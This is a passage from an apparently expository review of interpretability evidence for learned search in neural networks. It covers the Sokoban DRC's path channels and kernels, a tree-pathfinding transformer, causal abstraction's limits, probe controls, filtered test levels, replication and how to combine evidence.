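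The value iteration network stores one value per square. That is enough for navigation, where the player's square fully describes the state, but not for Sokoban. This could be one reason the network did so poorly on Sokoban in the comparison by Guez and colleagues.

Even with this design, the trained network may not perform value iteration on the real problem. Training sets the reward grid and the convolution weights, which may not match the game's actual rewards and moves. Researchers would still have to check the trained weights, as in any other network.

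### How the Sokoban network builds a route

The path channels of the DRC(3,3) mark where the agent will push boxes, and editing or wiping them changes how the agent plays. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues also studied the network's kernels to trace how the marks get there. A kernel is a small grid of weights, the same at every square, that sets how strongly a square's new activation depends on the old activations around it.

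To start a route, some kernels respond to the picture of the level by raising activations beside each box and target. Other kernels then extend these activations into longer segments, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a target lies six squares to the right of a box, the channel for pushes to the right fills in from both ends until the two segments meet.

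Separate kernels handle corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those for straight lines, so a segment tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

Left alone, a segment would run past the target or into a wall. The network prevents this by adding negative values at those squares. The same kernels that extend a plan also spread these negative values, so a segment that runs into an obstacle loses strength from the blocked end backwards. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20 × 20 level:

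1. A segment grows up the board from the target and reaches a junction, where it could continue up or turn left. It continues up because the straight kernels are stronger.
2. It meets a wall, turns, and then runs into a second wall.
3. A negative value appears at the second wall and spreads back along the segment, weakening the plan at the junction.
4. The turn to the left takes over, and the new segment joins the one growing from the box.

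To test this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values near the second wall to positive ones of the same size. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit across 512 levels, in cases where a planned square had lost more than half of its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. The edit stopped the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold imminent moves. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other functions of negative values in those channels, including avoiding deadlocks.

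However, the edit removes the negative signal and also adds a planned push, because a positive value at a wall represents one. The extension kernels would spread this push to its neighbours whether or not the network normally backtracks. Setting the negative values to zero would be a fairer test, because it would remove the negative signal without adding a planned push.

When a box has two possible routes, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The channels for imminent pushes inhibit each other at each square, so only one direction stays active there. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at the first step, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. This edit tests the explanation more cleanly than the edit at the wall, because it only removes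 a connection and doesn't write anything into the plan.

The channels for distant pushes are exempt from this competition, so they can keep a later push stored at a contested square. The competition's pattern of weights was in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

### Comparison with bidirectional search

Bush and colleagues had already noted that the agent's decoded plans seem to grow from both ends, as in bidirectional search, which runs one search from the start and another from the goal until they meet. If a solution is $d$ moves long and each position allows $b$ moves, bidirectional search examines about $2b^{d/2}$ positions instead of about $b^d$. With three moves per position and a 12-move solution, that is 1,458 positions instead of 531,441.

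Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model that says where each action leads, a rule for what to expand next, and a way to value the results. The network has a partial version of each:

| Component | Bidirectional search in Sokoban | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| States | Complete board positions, reached from either end | Squares, with an activation for each direction of push |
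| Transition model | The rules of the game | Kernels that move a plan one square, and negative values at obstacles |
| Expansion rule | Usually the positions nearest to each end first | All segments at once, straight ahead before turning |
| Evaluation | Length of the joined route | Strength of activation, with strong routes suppressing weak ones |

The transition model captures part of the game. A channel for the agent's downward steps copies the plan for pushing a box down and shifts it up by one square, where the player has to stand to make that push. But the kernels don't produce the board that would result from a push. In the tiny Sokoban level, the player has to foresee that a box on the near target will block the corridor behind it. A route built square by square for one box doesn't contain that information unless another part of the network adds it.

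Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They have also seen it change its plan, for no reason they could identify, when they moved the agent one square or slightly altered an obstacle. In one level from their 2024 paper, the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target. A search over complete positions would detect that the second box has nowhere to go. The network's computation therefore matches the search algorithm well in finding a route for one box, but much less well in choosing the order of the boxes, which is what makes many Sokoban levels hard.

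### Does the network value its routes?

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activations also work like Q-values. The activations spread positive and negative information along a route, and the network uses them to choose between directions. Q-values should fall as a route gets longer, because the game subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the activations don't record length. The network normally prefers short routes only because they connect first.

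The researchers confirmed this on a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing before the target. Both segments reached the target, but the left one arrived with a stronger activation because its last squares ran straight, and the network chose it. When they left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, the network chose the shorter route.

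The longer route is worth substantially less than the short one. If we count only pushes and assume that this is the last box, its discounted value is about 6.5, compared with about 8.5 for the short route. Value iteration would correct the mistake if it kept running, because with a discount below 1 its values converge to the right ones from any starting point. The network instead kept the longer route.

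This resembles breadth-first search, which also keeps the first route to arrive, but breadth-first search has no preference for straight lines. The starting memory was artificial, and the network might never produce two nearly complete routes of such different lengths by itself.

### Two findings about the same network

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC(3,3) does not search. They relied on the comparison with A\* and on their failure, using a probe, to find a separate value for each plan.

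The researchers trained probes to predict the output of the network's value head, which estimates the reward still to come. A probe that read the whole board accounted for 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer. Probes that read one square at a time accounted for 41.0% to 79.2%, but the researchers saw no sign that these predictions were the values of different plans. Averaging the activations over the board worked almost as well as reading every square, so they suspected that the whole-board probe was mostly counting the steps the agent planned to take.

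This was always weak evidence that the network doesn't compare plans. The value head gives one number for the whole position, which mainly reflects the plan the agent will follow, so a probe that learns to predict that number is never trained on the value of a rejected plan. The later work also suggests that nothing resembling a value turned up at individual squares because the network's routes compete by the strength of their activations, which isn't in units of reward.

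The 2024 paper also reported no evidence of several simultaneous plans or of a mechanism for choosing between them. The later paper found both in the same network. Two routes for one box can be active together, and inhibition between channels selects one. For routes of a single box, this removes the researchers' reasons for doubting that the network searches.

Whether it overturns their conclusion depends on what counts as evaluating a plan's predicted outcome. Their 2024 definition of search allows rough, heuristic evaluation. A route that runs into a wall loses activation strength because the network has, in effect, detected that the push is impossible. The final choice also depends on which route connects first, but breadth-first search chooses the same way and is undoubtedly a search algorithm. So if activation strength counts as a value, the network does search for routes under the 2024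 definition.

The evidence doesn't show that the network searches for complete solutions. The network could search for each box's route and use learned rules to decide which box goes first. The low-confidence finding may still hold for that decision, because the later paper doesn't explain how the network makes it.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist, with a learned value function that differs from its training reward. Their best example of the difference is the network's choice of the 13-square route. However, that preference comes from how fast and how strongly activations spread, so it may be a side effect of the mechanism rather than a separate goal. In ordinary levels, a side effect and a separate goal would be hard to tell apart.

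### A transformer that works backwards from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) matched a small transformer to a known algorithm in more detail in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes, with at most two branches below each node. The network received a shuffled list of links, a goal at the end of a branch and the root of the tree, and had to output the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

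Take this smaller tree, in which the root is 4 and the goal is 6:

```
        4
      /   \
     2     8
    / \   / \
   5   1 3   6
```

At the root, 4, the network has to choose between 2 and 8, and it can't tell from those two nodes alone which one leads to the goal, 6. Every node has only one parent, so there is only one path up from 6, which goes through 8 to 4. The correct first step from 4 is therefore 8. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that solving the task from the root requires first finding the path back from the goal.

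Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network works backward from the goal, one link per layer, starting in the second layer. The first layer attaches each parent to its child in the list of links and copies the goal to the last position of the input. In each later layer, an attention head finds the link whose child is the current node and copies the parent. The second layer writes node 8 and the third writes node 4. With six layers, the network can climb at most five links this way.

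The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer *ℓ* only writes the node *ℓ* − 1 links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. Few other tests in this field check a prediction this exact. The researchers swapped these outputs between such trees and measured how much of its performance the network kept. For paths of up to five links, it kept close to 100%.

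For longer paths, the network works on several parts of the tree at once. It uses input positions that it doesn't need for the task, such as commas, to climb from other nodes, then joins the pieces of path at the last position. Replacing the activations at these spare positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links, little effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

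The network also has a fallback heuristic, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This rule is useless at the root of the small tree, because both 2 and 8 have children. It helps on long paths in the training trees, which have fewer side branches.

The evidence for a known algorithm is much stronger here than in the Sokoban network, but the algorithm isn't search as Taufeeque and colleagues use the term. Climbing from child to parent never produces two candidate paths, so the network has nothing to evaluate or select. The parallel pieces come closer to search because some of them turn out to be irrelevant, but the network joins overlapping pieces without needing to judge which is better.

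The number of layers needed can at least distinguish this method from the one that Saparov and colleagues described in their graph transformers. Climbing 16 links one at a time takes 16 layers, while their method, which doubles the distance at each layer, takes four.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled lists of links but analyzed its computation only on lists that run from the ends of the branches towards the root. They report that the network seemed to use similar mechanisms for other orders, with small differences, but they did not study those cases in detail.

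### Can any network match any algorithm?

A match between a network and an algorithm is weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm if the network would also match many others. Researchers define a match precisely using causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from 2021 onwards. They represent the algorithm as a set of variables that depend on each other, then test whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

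For example, suppose an algorithm receives four items and reports whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. Given red, red, blue and green, the answers are yes and no, so it reports "different". Replacing the first answer with the one from an input whose first two items differ makes both answers no, so the algorithm reports "same". If the network stores the first answer in an identifiable place, replacing the activations there with those from a run on the other input should make the network report "same" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

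Because the stored answer may be spread over many neurons, Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, trains a mapping that transforms the activations so that each of the algorithm's variables is in a separate part of the result. In the original version, this mapping is a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that restriction and under certain assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that its activations can be set to produce any output, and that the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the layers. A mapping with access to the whole input can compute the algorithm's variables and then set the activations to give the output the algorithm requires, so the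 mapping does the computation that the researchers were hoping to find in the network.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. On the four-item task, linear mappings matched the algorithm worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible mappings matched it almost perfectly in every layer. With the most flexible mapping, even an untrained network reached a match of over 80%. They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Flexible mappings reached a 100% match even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

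*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive view of computation, almost any physical system carries out any program. The theorem applies even when the researcher tests causes and effects, although many had expected that requiring the right causes and effects would solve this problem.

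For mazes without loops, dead-end filling and breadth-first search could therefore both get a perfect score on the same network, since they give the same answers. Sutter and colleagues discuss several replies to this objection. One is to allow only linear mappings, to which the theorem doesn't apply. This assumes that networks store information linearly, which a network might not do. A linear mapping can also compute part of the answer itself, since its score was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

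Another reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on a different set, it did badly. A mapping that reads a variable the network really computes should not depend on which names are in the sentence, so testing on new names can help identify mappings that don't read such a variable. A researcher can also report how complex the mapping has to be. In the largest language model tested, simpler mappings became sufficient as training went on, and linear ones came close only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal rule for choosing between accuracy and simplicity.

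The objection has less force against the Sokoban and tree studies because neither used a trained, flexible mapping to link the network to its algorithm. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the complete output of an attention head, while Taufeeque and colleagues read individual channels and the weights between them. Taufeeque and colleagues still had some freedom in interpreting the channels. They labelled the 96 channels by hand, could not interpret 21 of them, and had to correct for channels whose marks sit up to two squares away from the square they describe. They checked their labels by using a linear regression to predict each channel from the board and the agent's future moves. For the channels that mark box pushes, the predictions had a 66.4% correlation with the real activations, while predictions from the board alone had a correlation below 20% for every channel.

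Their description of the algorithm is less specific than their labels suggest. "Bidirectional search" could refer to a program that compares complete solutions or to one that grows segments of a route towards each other, and only the second has good support. A stronger test would specify rival algorithms in full and use swaps that should have different outcomes under each. In the example with the muddy cell, a researcher could wait until the values have settled and then replace the activations at P with those from a maze where the clean route is blocked. Under value iteration, the preferred first move would change from P back to M. The swap would change nothing under breadth-first search from the goal, because that search chose M in round 2.

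## Controls, baselines and replication

Bush and colleagues used probes to predict future box pushes from the second layer of a DRC, with a macro F1 of 0.93. That score means little without a baseline from the same kind of probe trained where there is no plan to find. Edits, lesions and thinking steps need comparisons too, and each control rules out only one rival explanation.

### Probes on the raw board

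Bush and colleagues' probes on the raw board test whether a probe can work out the plan from the picture by itself. Averaging the scores they report for the five answers gives these macro F1 values:

| What the probe reads | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 × 3 patch | Agent's steps, one square | Agent's steps, 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Network's memory, best layer | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

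The raw-board probe for a single square is a weak baseline. Its input is only seven numbers encoding what is on that square, while the memory probe receives 32. For box pushes, it never predicts "up", "down" or "left". Giving it a 3 × 3 patch doubles its score and shrinks the gap from about 0.7 to 0.4, so the size of the network's apparent advantage depends on how much of the board the control receives.

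This control also doesn't rule out an effect of the network's architecture. A convolutional network mixes information from neighbouring squares in every layer, even before training, so the numbers it stores at one square already depend on nearby walls, boxes and targets. A linear probe might read part of a route from that mixture. To test for this, researchers need to probe an untrained network.

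### Untrained networks and control tasks

As a control, Jenner and colleagues ran their probe on a copy of the chess network Leela with random weights, where it found the right square 15% of the time. Guessing among the 64 squares would succeed 1.6% of the time, but the fair baseline for the trained network is 15%, because the probe reaches that accuracy even on a network that has learned nothing.

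Neither Sokoban group reports the same control for the DRC. The closest substitute comes from Bush and colleagues, who probed early checkpoints and found lower scores than in the finished network. But their labels came from each checkpoint's own later behaviour, and a barely trained agent moves erratically, so its low scores could mean either that it stores no plan or that its moves are unpredictable. A cleaner control would replay the finished agent's episodes through an untrained copy and train a probe on the copy's activations to predict the finished agent's moves.

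Networks with random weights in some or all layers can do well on tasks or interpretability scores. In 2024 Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas froze the inner layers of transformers at their random starting values and trained only the layers that encode the input and read out the answer. These networks learned modular arithmetic, bracket matching and the recall of stored associations. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a small number of active features. Automated scores rated the features from random transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones.

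Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on their Sokoban network and compared their features with a simpler baseline, the network's individual channels. The autoencoders' features for the agent's next action scored 5.9% lower in F1 on average than single channels. Without this comparison, the autoencoders would have seemed necessary for finding such features.

Probing an untrained network shows how much information comes from the network's design. A *control task* shows how much the probe can memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 for probes that read parts of speech from language models. They gave every word a fixed random label and trained the same probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a high score showed the probe's own capacity to memorise. They called the difference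 between the real and random scores *selectivity*. Linear probes and small neural-network probes did almost equally well on parts of speech, but the neural-network probes were much better at predicting the random labels, so their part-of-speech scores were weaker evidence about the language model.

In Sokoban, a researcher could assign a random direction to every 3 × 3 arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, and train a probe to predict it. Bush and colleagues' one-square probe has only 160 weights, so it could memorise few of these labels. Neither Sokoban group reports such a test, but Bush and colleagues did get a mostly negative result when they trained probes with 10,240 weights on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board, and the researchers concluded that the agent doesn't store its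 plan as a list such as "left, left, up". Because their method can produce evidence against one account of how the agent stores its plan, its evidence for another is more credible.

Neighbouring steps of an episode have almost the same board and almost the same correct answers, so splitting a probe's data randomly by time step would put near-copies of the test cases in the training set. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their validation set as 20% of the time steps from the hard levels, but their appendix describes sampling whole levels, which would avoid the problem. Bush and colleagues took training and test episodes from separate sets of levels.

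### Controls for edits, lesions and timing

The remaining controls compare one disturbance, or one moment in an episode, with another:

| Control | What it excludes | Who used it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of similar size | Any disturbance would change the route | Bush and colleagues | The edit may leave a different contradiction in memory from a random one |
| Wiping an equal number of other channels | The damage depends only on how much is removed | Taufeeque and colleagues, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* | The chosen channels may hold larger values |
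| Non-cycle steps at the same time in an episode | Plans improve with time anyway | Taufeeque and colleagues | Levels where the agent paces may be harder |

Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan in the 200 corridor levels that it fails without thinking time, using random vectors as a control. In the second layer, edits to the agent's planned steps worked well, but edits to the planned box push worked no better than random vectors. Without the control, any success with the box edits would have looked like evidence that the layer controls the box plan.

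The uncertainty in their main editing experiments is probably larger than the reported figures suggest. The standard deviations describe variation between five probes trained on the same network. The 200 levels of each type come from 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. If the versions of one design tend to succeed or fail together, the sample is closer to 25 than to 200. For the success rate of 80.6% with box pushes in the third layer, the standard error from the choice of levels alone would be

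$$\sqrt{\frac{0.806 \times 0.194}{25}} \approx 0.08,$$

or about eight points, compared with a reported standard deviation of 2.4. The gap over random vectors, which succeeded 4.1% of the time, easily survives this correction. The gaps in the first layer are less secure.

Comparisons between architectures also need matched baselines. In the thinking-step test by Guez and colleagues, the fully connected LSTM that gained nothing had one layer and one tick per step. Ten forced NOOPs gave it 10 extra ticks, while a DRC(3,3) got 30 ticks through three layers. A DRC(1,1) is the fairer comparison, and it also benefits from thinking time. A baseline's solve rate also depends on the tuning and training it receives, as well as its design. Guez and colleagues treated the value iteration network generously, trying 102 settings on Sokoban and averaging its five best runs. Their version of the imagination-augmented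 agent solved 84% of levels against the 90% its designers reported, partly because they did not train its model of the game in advance.

### Levels chosen by a network's failures

All three groups that found a benefit from thinking steps measured it on Boxoban's medium levels. These are the levels that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times in a row with its memory reset before every move, so the set is full of levels where acting from a blank memory, after little computation, goes wrong. In normal play, a DRC's memory is blank only at the start of a level, and thinking steps give the network more computation at that point, before it acts.

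Filtering of this kind can greatly enlarge an effect. In an invented example, a small network solves 950 of 1,000 newly generated levels, no network solves another 40, and the last 10 can be solved only with extra thinking steps. Those steps raise the solve rate by 1 point on the whole collection, but by 20 points if the researcher first discards the 950 levels the small network solves.

The filter affects how large the benefit looks and how often the network seems to need it in ordinary play, but it did not create the benefit. A network that can't use extra ticks gains nothing from them on any set of levels, and the choice of levels can't explain why decoded plans get longer while the agent waits.

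We can estimate the benefit on ordinary levels. The filtering network solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, so at most about 5% of new levels could have entered the medium set. If all of the benefit comes from such levels, a gain of 4.7 points on medium levels corresponds to at most

$$0.05 \times 4.7 \approx 0.24$$

points on unfiltered ones. The sample of 1,000 unfiltered levels that Taufeeque and colleagues used is too small to detect this, because their DRC fails only seven of those levels to begin with. However, the full Boxoban unfiltered test set has 100,000 levels, where the same gain would be about 235 extra solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues' figures for levels that thinking fixed and spoiled imply a chance variation of only about 20 levels, so the test is feasible.

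It would also reveal any harm from thinking time that doesn't show up on the medium set. The filter removed the levels that a small network solves easily, where thinking time can't help much but can still replace a good first move with a worse one. If it made the network fail one in 400 of these levels that it would otherwise solve, the net benefit on ordinary levels would vanish.

Researchers could also vary the filter itself. The predictions differ depending on whether thinking steps mainly repair the blank start or help the network with difficult levels in general:

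| How researchers choose the levels | Thinking mainly repairs the blank start | Thinking helps with difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of a network with its memory reset | Large gain | Large gain |
| Failures of an equally strong network that keeps its memory | Much smaller gain | Similar gain |
| Length of the shortest solution, with no network involved | Little relation to length | Larger gain on longer levels |

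The second row is the most informative because both filters would produce hard levels, but only one would select for levels that a network fails when it starts with a blank memory. The two filtering networks need to be trained to the same solve rate because a weaker one would let easier levels through.

Some existing evidence avoids the filter. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent on 23 public level sets, with about 1,160 levels in total. With the best number of thinking steps for each set, it solved 27 more levels than with none. The true gain is probably smaller, because no single setting could have solved more levels in total, and the measured gain could not be negative when zero steps was one of the options. The agent also used a makeshift output layer, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

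The corridor levels of Bush and colleagues also avoid the filter, and thinking steps made a large difference on them. The researchers designed these levels so that a hasty first push leads into a trap, so the results show how much extra ticks can help, but not how often a normal level requires them.

Boxoban's hard set has a different bias, because it consists of levels that a trained DRC(3,3) failed ten times. Some of those failures must come from quirks of that particular trained network or from weaknesses of the DRC(3,3) design. Comparing a new DRC(3,3) with a ResNet on these levels is therefore biased against the DRC(3,3), because the levels were selected using a DRC(3,3)'s failures and not a ResNet's. The filter for Leela's chess puzzles raises a related problem, since it kept puzzles that a much weaker network failed.

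### Networks whose method is already known

A control can show that a result isn't trivial, but it doesn't measure how often a network without search would produce the same result. To measure that, researchers need a group of networks known to search and another known to use only heuristics.

Programmers can write one Sokoban player that runs a search for each move and another that follows fixed rules such as "push the nearest box", "keep boxes out of corners" and "don't block an entrance that another box needs". Researchers would train one group of DRC(3,3) networks to imitate each player. In the group that imitates the searching player, they would also train each network's memory to hold the positions the search is considering at each tick, because a network trained only to copy the moves could learn heuristics instead. They would then run every test on both groups: thinking steps, pacing,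 larger boards, probes, edits and lesions.

The two groups must play about equally well on the test levels. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from skill alone. Matching them is hard on medium levels, where nobody has written a set of rules that plays as well as a good search. Researchers could start with levels that both players usually solve. They would also need many networks of each kind. If none of ten heuristic networks shows a signature, as many as 26% of such networks could still show one, at the usual 95% confidence level.

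A second approach is to build the algorithm into the weights. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into a working transformer. Researchers then know what the network computes, but its activations are much tidier than those of a trained network, so a test that succeeds on a compiled network may fail on a trained one.

No published study seems to have run these planning tests on a searching network and a heuristic network matched in this way. The closest is a 2024 study by Stephen Chung, Scott Niekum and David Krueger, who tried to predict the future actions of several kinds of agent from their internal computations. The plans of agents that search explicitly were more useful for prediction than the activations of a DRC or of a conventional agent without planning machinery. But the predictor received the searching agents' plans already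 written out, which is much easier than finding a plan hidden in activations. The researchers also assumed that the conventional agent did not plan, and probes have found plans in ResNets trained on Sokoban.

There is partial evidence that extrapolation, used as a test for search, can err in both directions. Recurrent networks extrapolated on strings of bits, a task that involves no search, while MuZero searches but did not generalise strongly to new mazes. Similar evidence would be useful for tests based on thinking steps or on plans that probes can read, because researchers still have to guess how often those tests err in each direction.

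### Which findings researchers have repeated

| Finding | Replication | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps help on medium levels | Three studies | Network design, training levels and the filtered test set |
| Probes can read and edit a plan in the DRC | Two studies | Network design and game |
| Kernels extend routes from boxes and targets | One main network and four further training seeds, by one team | Design, training recipe and analysts |
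| Leela uses information about a later move | Three studies | The network's weights |

The first result is well supported as an observation, because all three groups' agents gained from thinking steps despite differing in step penalty, input format, training length and available actions. Guez and colleagues also tested five trained networks, which protects better against a lucky training run than testing one. But repeating an experiment on the same filtered levels also repeats the filter's bias. The two later studies also aren't fully independent of each other, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both.

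Retraining the agent was harder than repeating the test. Taufeeque and colleagues call the replication challenging and note that another group's DRC(3,3) learned more slowly and reached a lower peak than the original. Their own DRC(3,3) and ResNet matched the published learning curves, but their DRC(1,1) did not, and its training was unstable. They trained five copies of each design and picked one for detailed study. This is reasonable when the analysis takes months, but conclusions about internal details then apply only to that copy until someone checks the others.

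The same team later examined the route-building mechanism in four more seeds and found similar results, so the mechanism doesn't depend on one set of starting weights. A team that knows what it is looking for could still read the same pattern into ambiguous channels. An independent group could test this by labelling the channels without seeing the published labels.

Cruz, and later Sandmann and colleagues, repeated the patching and probing experiments on Leela independently of the original team, and extended them to longer sequences of moves and to puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Both used the network that Jenner and colleagues had prepared, and both found that the same attention head, L12H12, was involved. This makes a mistake in the first analysis less likely, but it doesn't show that another chess network, or the same design trained again, would learn to look ahead in the same way.

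The evidence about learned search rests heavily on one family of recurrent networks, one puzzle game and one chess network. Bush and colleagues also probed a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man game, but they describe those results as preliminary and leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Like the puzzle game, Pac-Man involves local movement on a grid, which suits the DRC's grid-shaped memory.

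Guez and colleagues ran the thinking-step test only on Sokoban, but they also trained DRCs on Boxworld, where the same test would be useful. In Boxworld, the agent collects keys to open coloured boxes. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make the goal unreachable, just as a wrong move can in Sokoban. The trained DRC(3,3) solves nearly every Boxworld level, so a new experiment would need longer key sequences or a copy of the network from earlier in training to leave room for improvement.

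### Adding up the evidence

This example uses invented rates throughout. Suppose that 90% of searching networks benefit from thinking steps, and so do 45% of heuristic networks. A researcher who thinks search and heuristics equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. A positive result multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.90}{0.45} = 2,$$

which raises the probability of search from 50% to 67%. A negative result multiplies the odds by $0.10/0.55 \approx 0.18$ and lowers the probability to about 15%. With these rates, a failure is more informative than a success, provided that the network could have shown the effect at all.

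Now add a second signature with the same rates, such as a decoded plan that becomes more accurate while the agent waits. It is tempting to multiply again and get odds of 4 to 1. This is valid only if, within each group, networks that show one signature are no more likely than the rest to show the other. In general,

$$\frac{P(A, B \mid \text{search})}{P(A, B \mid \text{heuristics})} = \frac{P(A \mid \text{search})}{P(A \mid \text{heuristics})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{search})}{P(B \mid A, \text{heuristics})}$$

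where $A$ and $B$ are the two signatures. Both could have a common cause, because a network that spreads constraints from square to square would solve more levels with extra ticks and would also extend its plan during them. The last fraction depends on how tightly this cause links them:

| Among networks that show the first signature | Searching networks that also show the second | Heuristic networks that also show the second | Odds after both |
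|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures unrelated | 90% | 45% | 4 to 1 |
| Partly shared cause | 95% | 80% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Same cause | 100% | 100% | 2 to 1 |

If two signatures have the same cause, the second experiment adds no evidence, however carefully it was done. Five such signatures, each with odds of 2 to 1, would leave the odds at 2 to 1, while multiplying them would give 32 to 1. A test that can separate the signatures is more useful. For example, a network that only fills in dead ends will give the wrong answer on a maze with one loop, even if it improves with every extra round.

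Flexible analysis weakens evidence in a similar way. Suppose a researcher tries three settings, counts the signature as present if it appears in any of them, and the three results are independent. The chance of a positive result rises to 99.9% for searching networks and to $1 - 0.55^3 \approx 83\%$ for heuristic ones. The ratio of these chances falls from 2 to about 1.2, so a positive result is much weaker evidence of search.

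### Checklist of design errors

- Selecting test problems by the failures of a network that lacks the ability under test, then measuring the benefit of that ability on the same problems.
- Reporting the best of several thinking times, edit strengths or training runs without confirming it on new levels.
- Comparing a probe only with the raw input or with chance when an untrained network could provide a higher baseline.
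- Taking labels from an early checkpoint's own behaviour and treating its low probe score as proof that it stores no plan.
- Splitting probe data by time step, so that near-copies of the test cases appear in training.
- Counting rotated or reflected levels as independent problems.
- Giving the comparison network fewer ticks, fewer weights or less tuning than the network of interest.
- Treating failure as evidence against search when the network has no memory to use extra time, or when its activations fade on a larger board.
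- Counting a second analysis of the same weights as evidence about other networks.
- Multiplying the evidence from signatures that one simpler mechanism would produce together.
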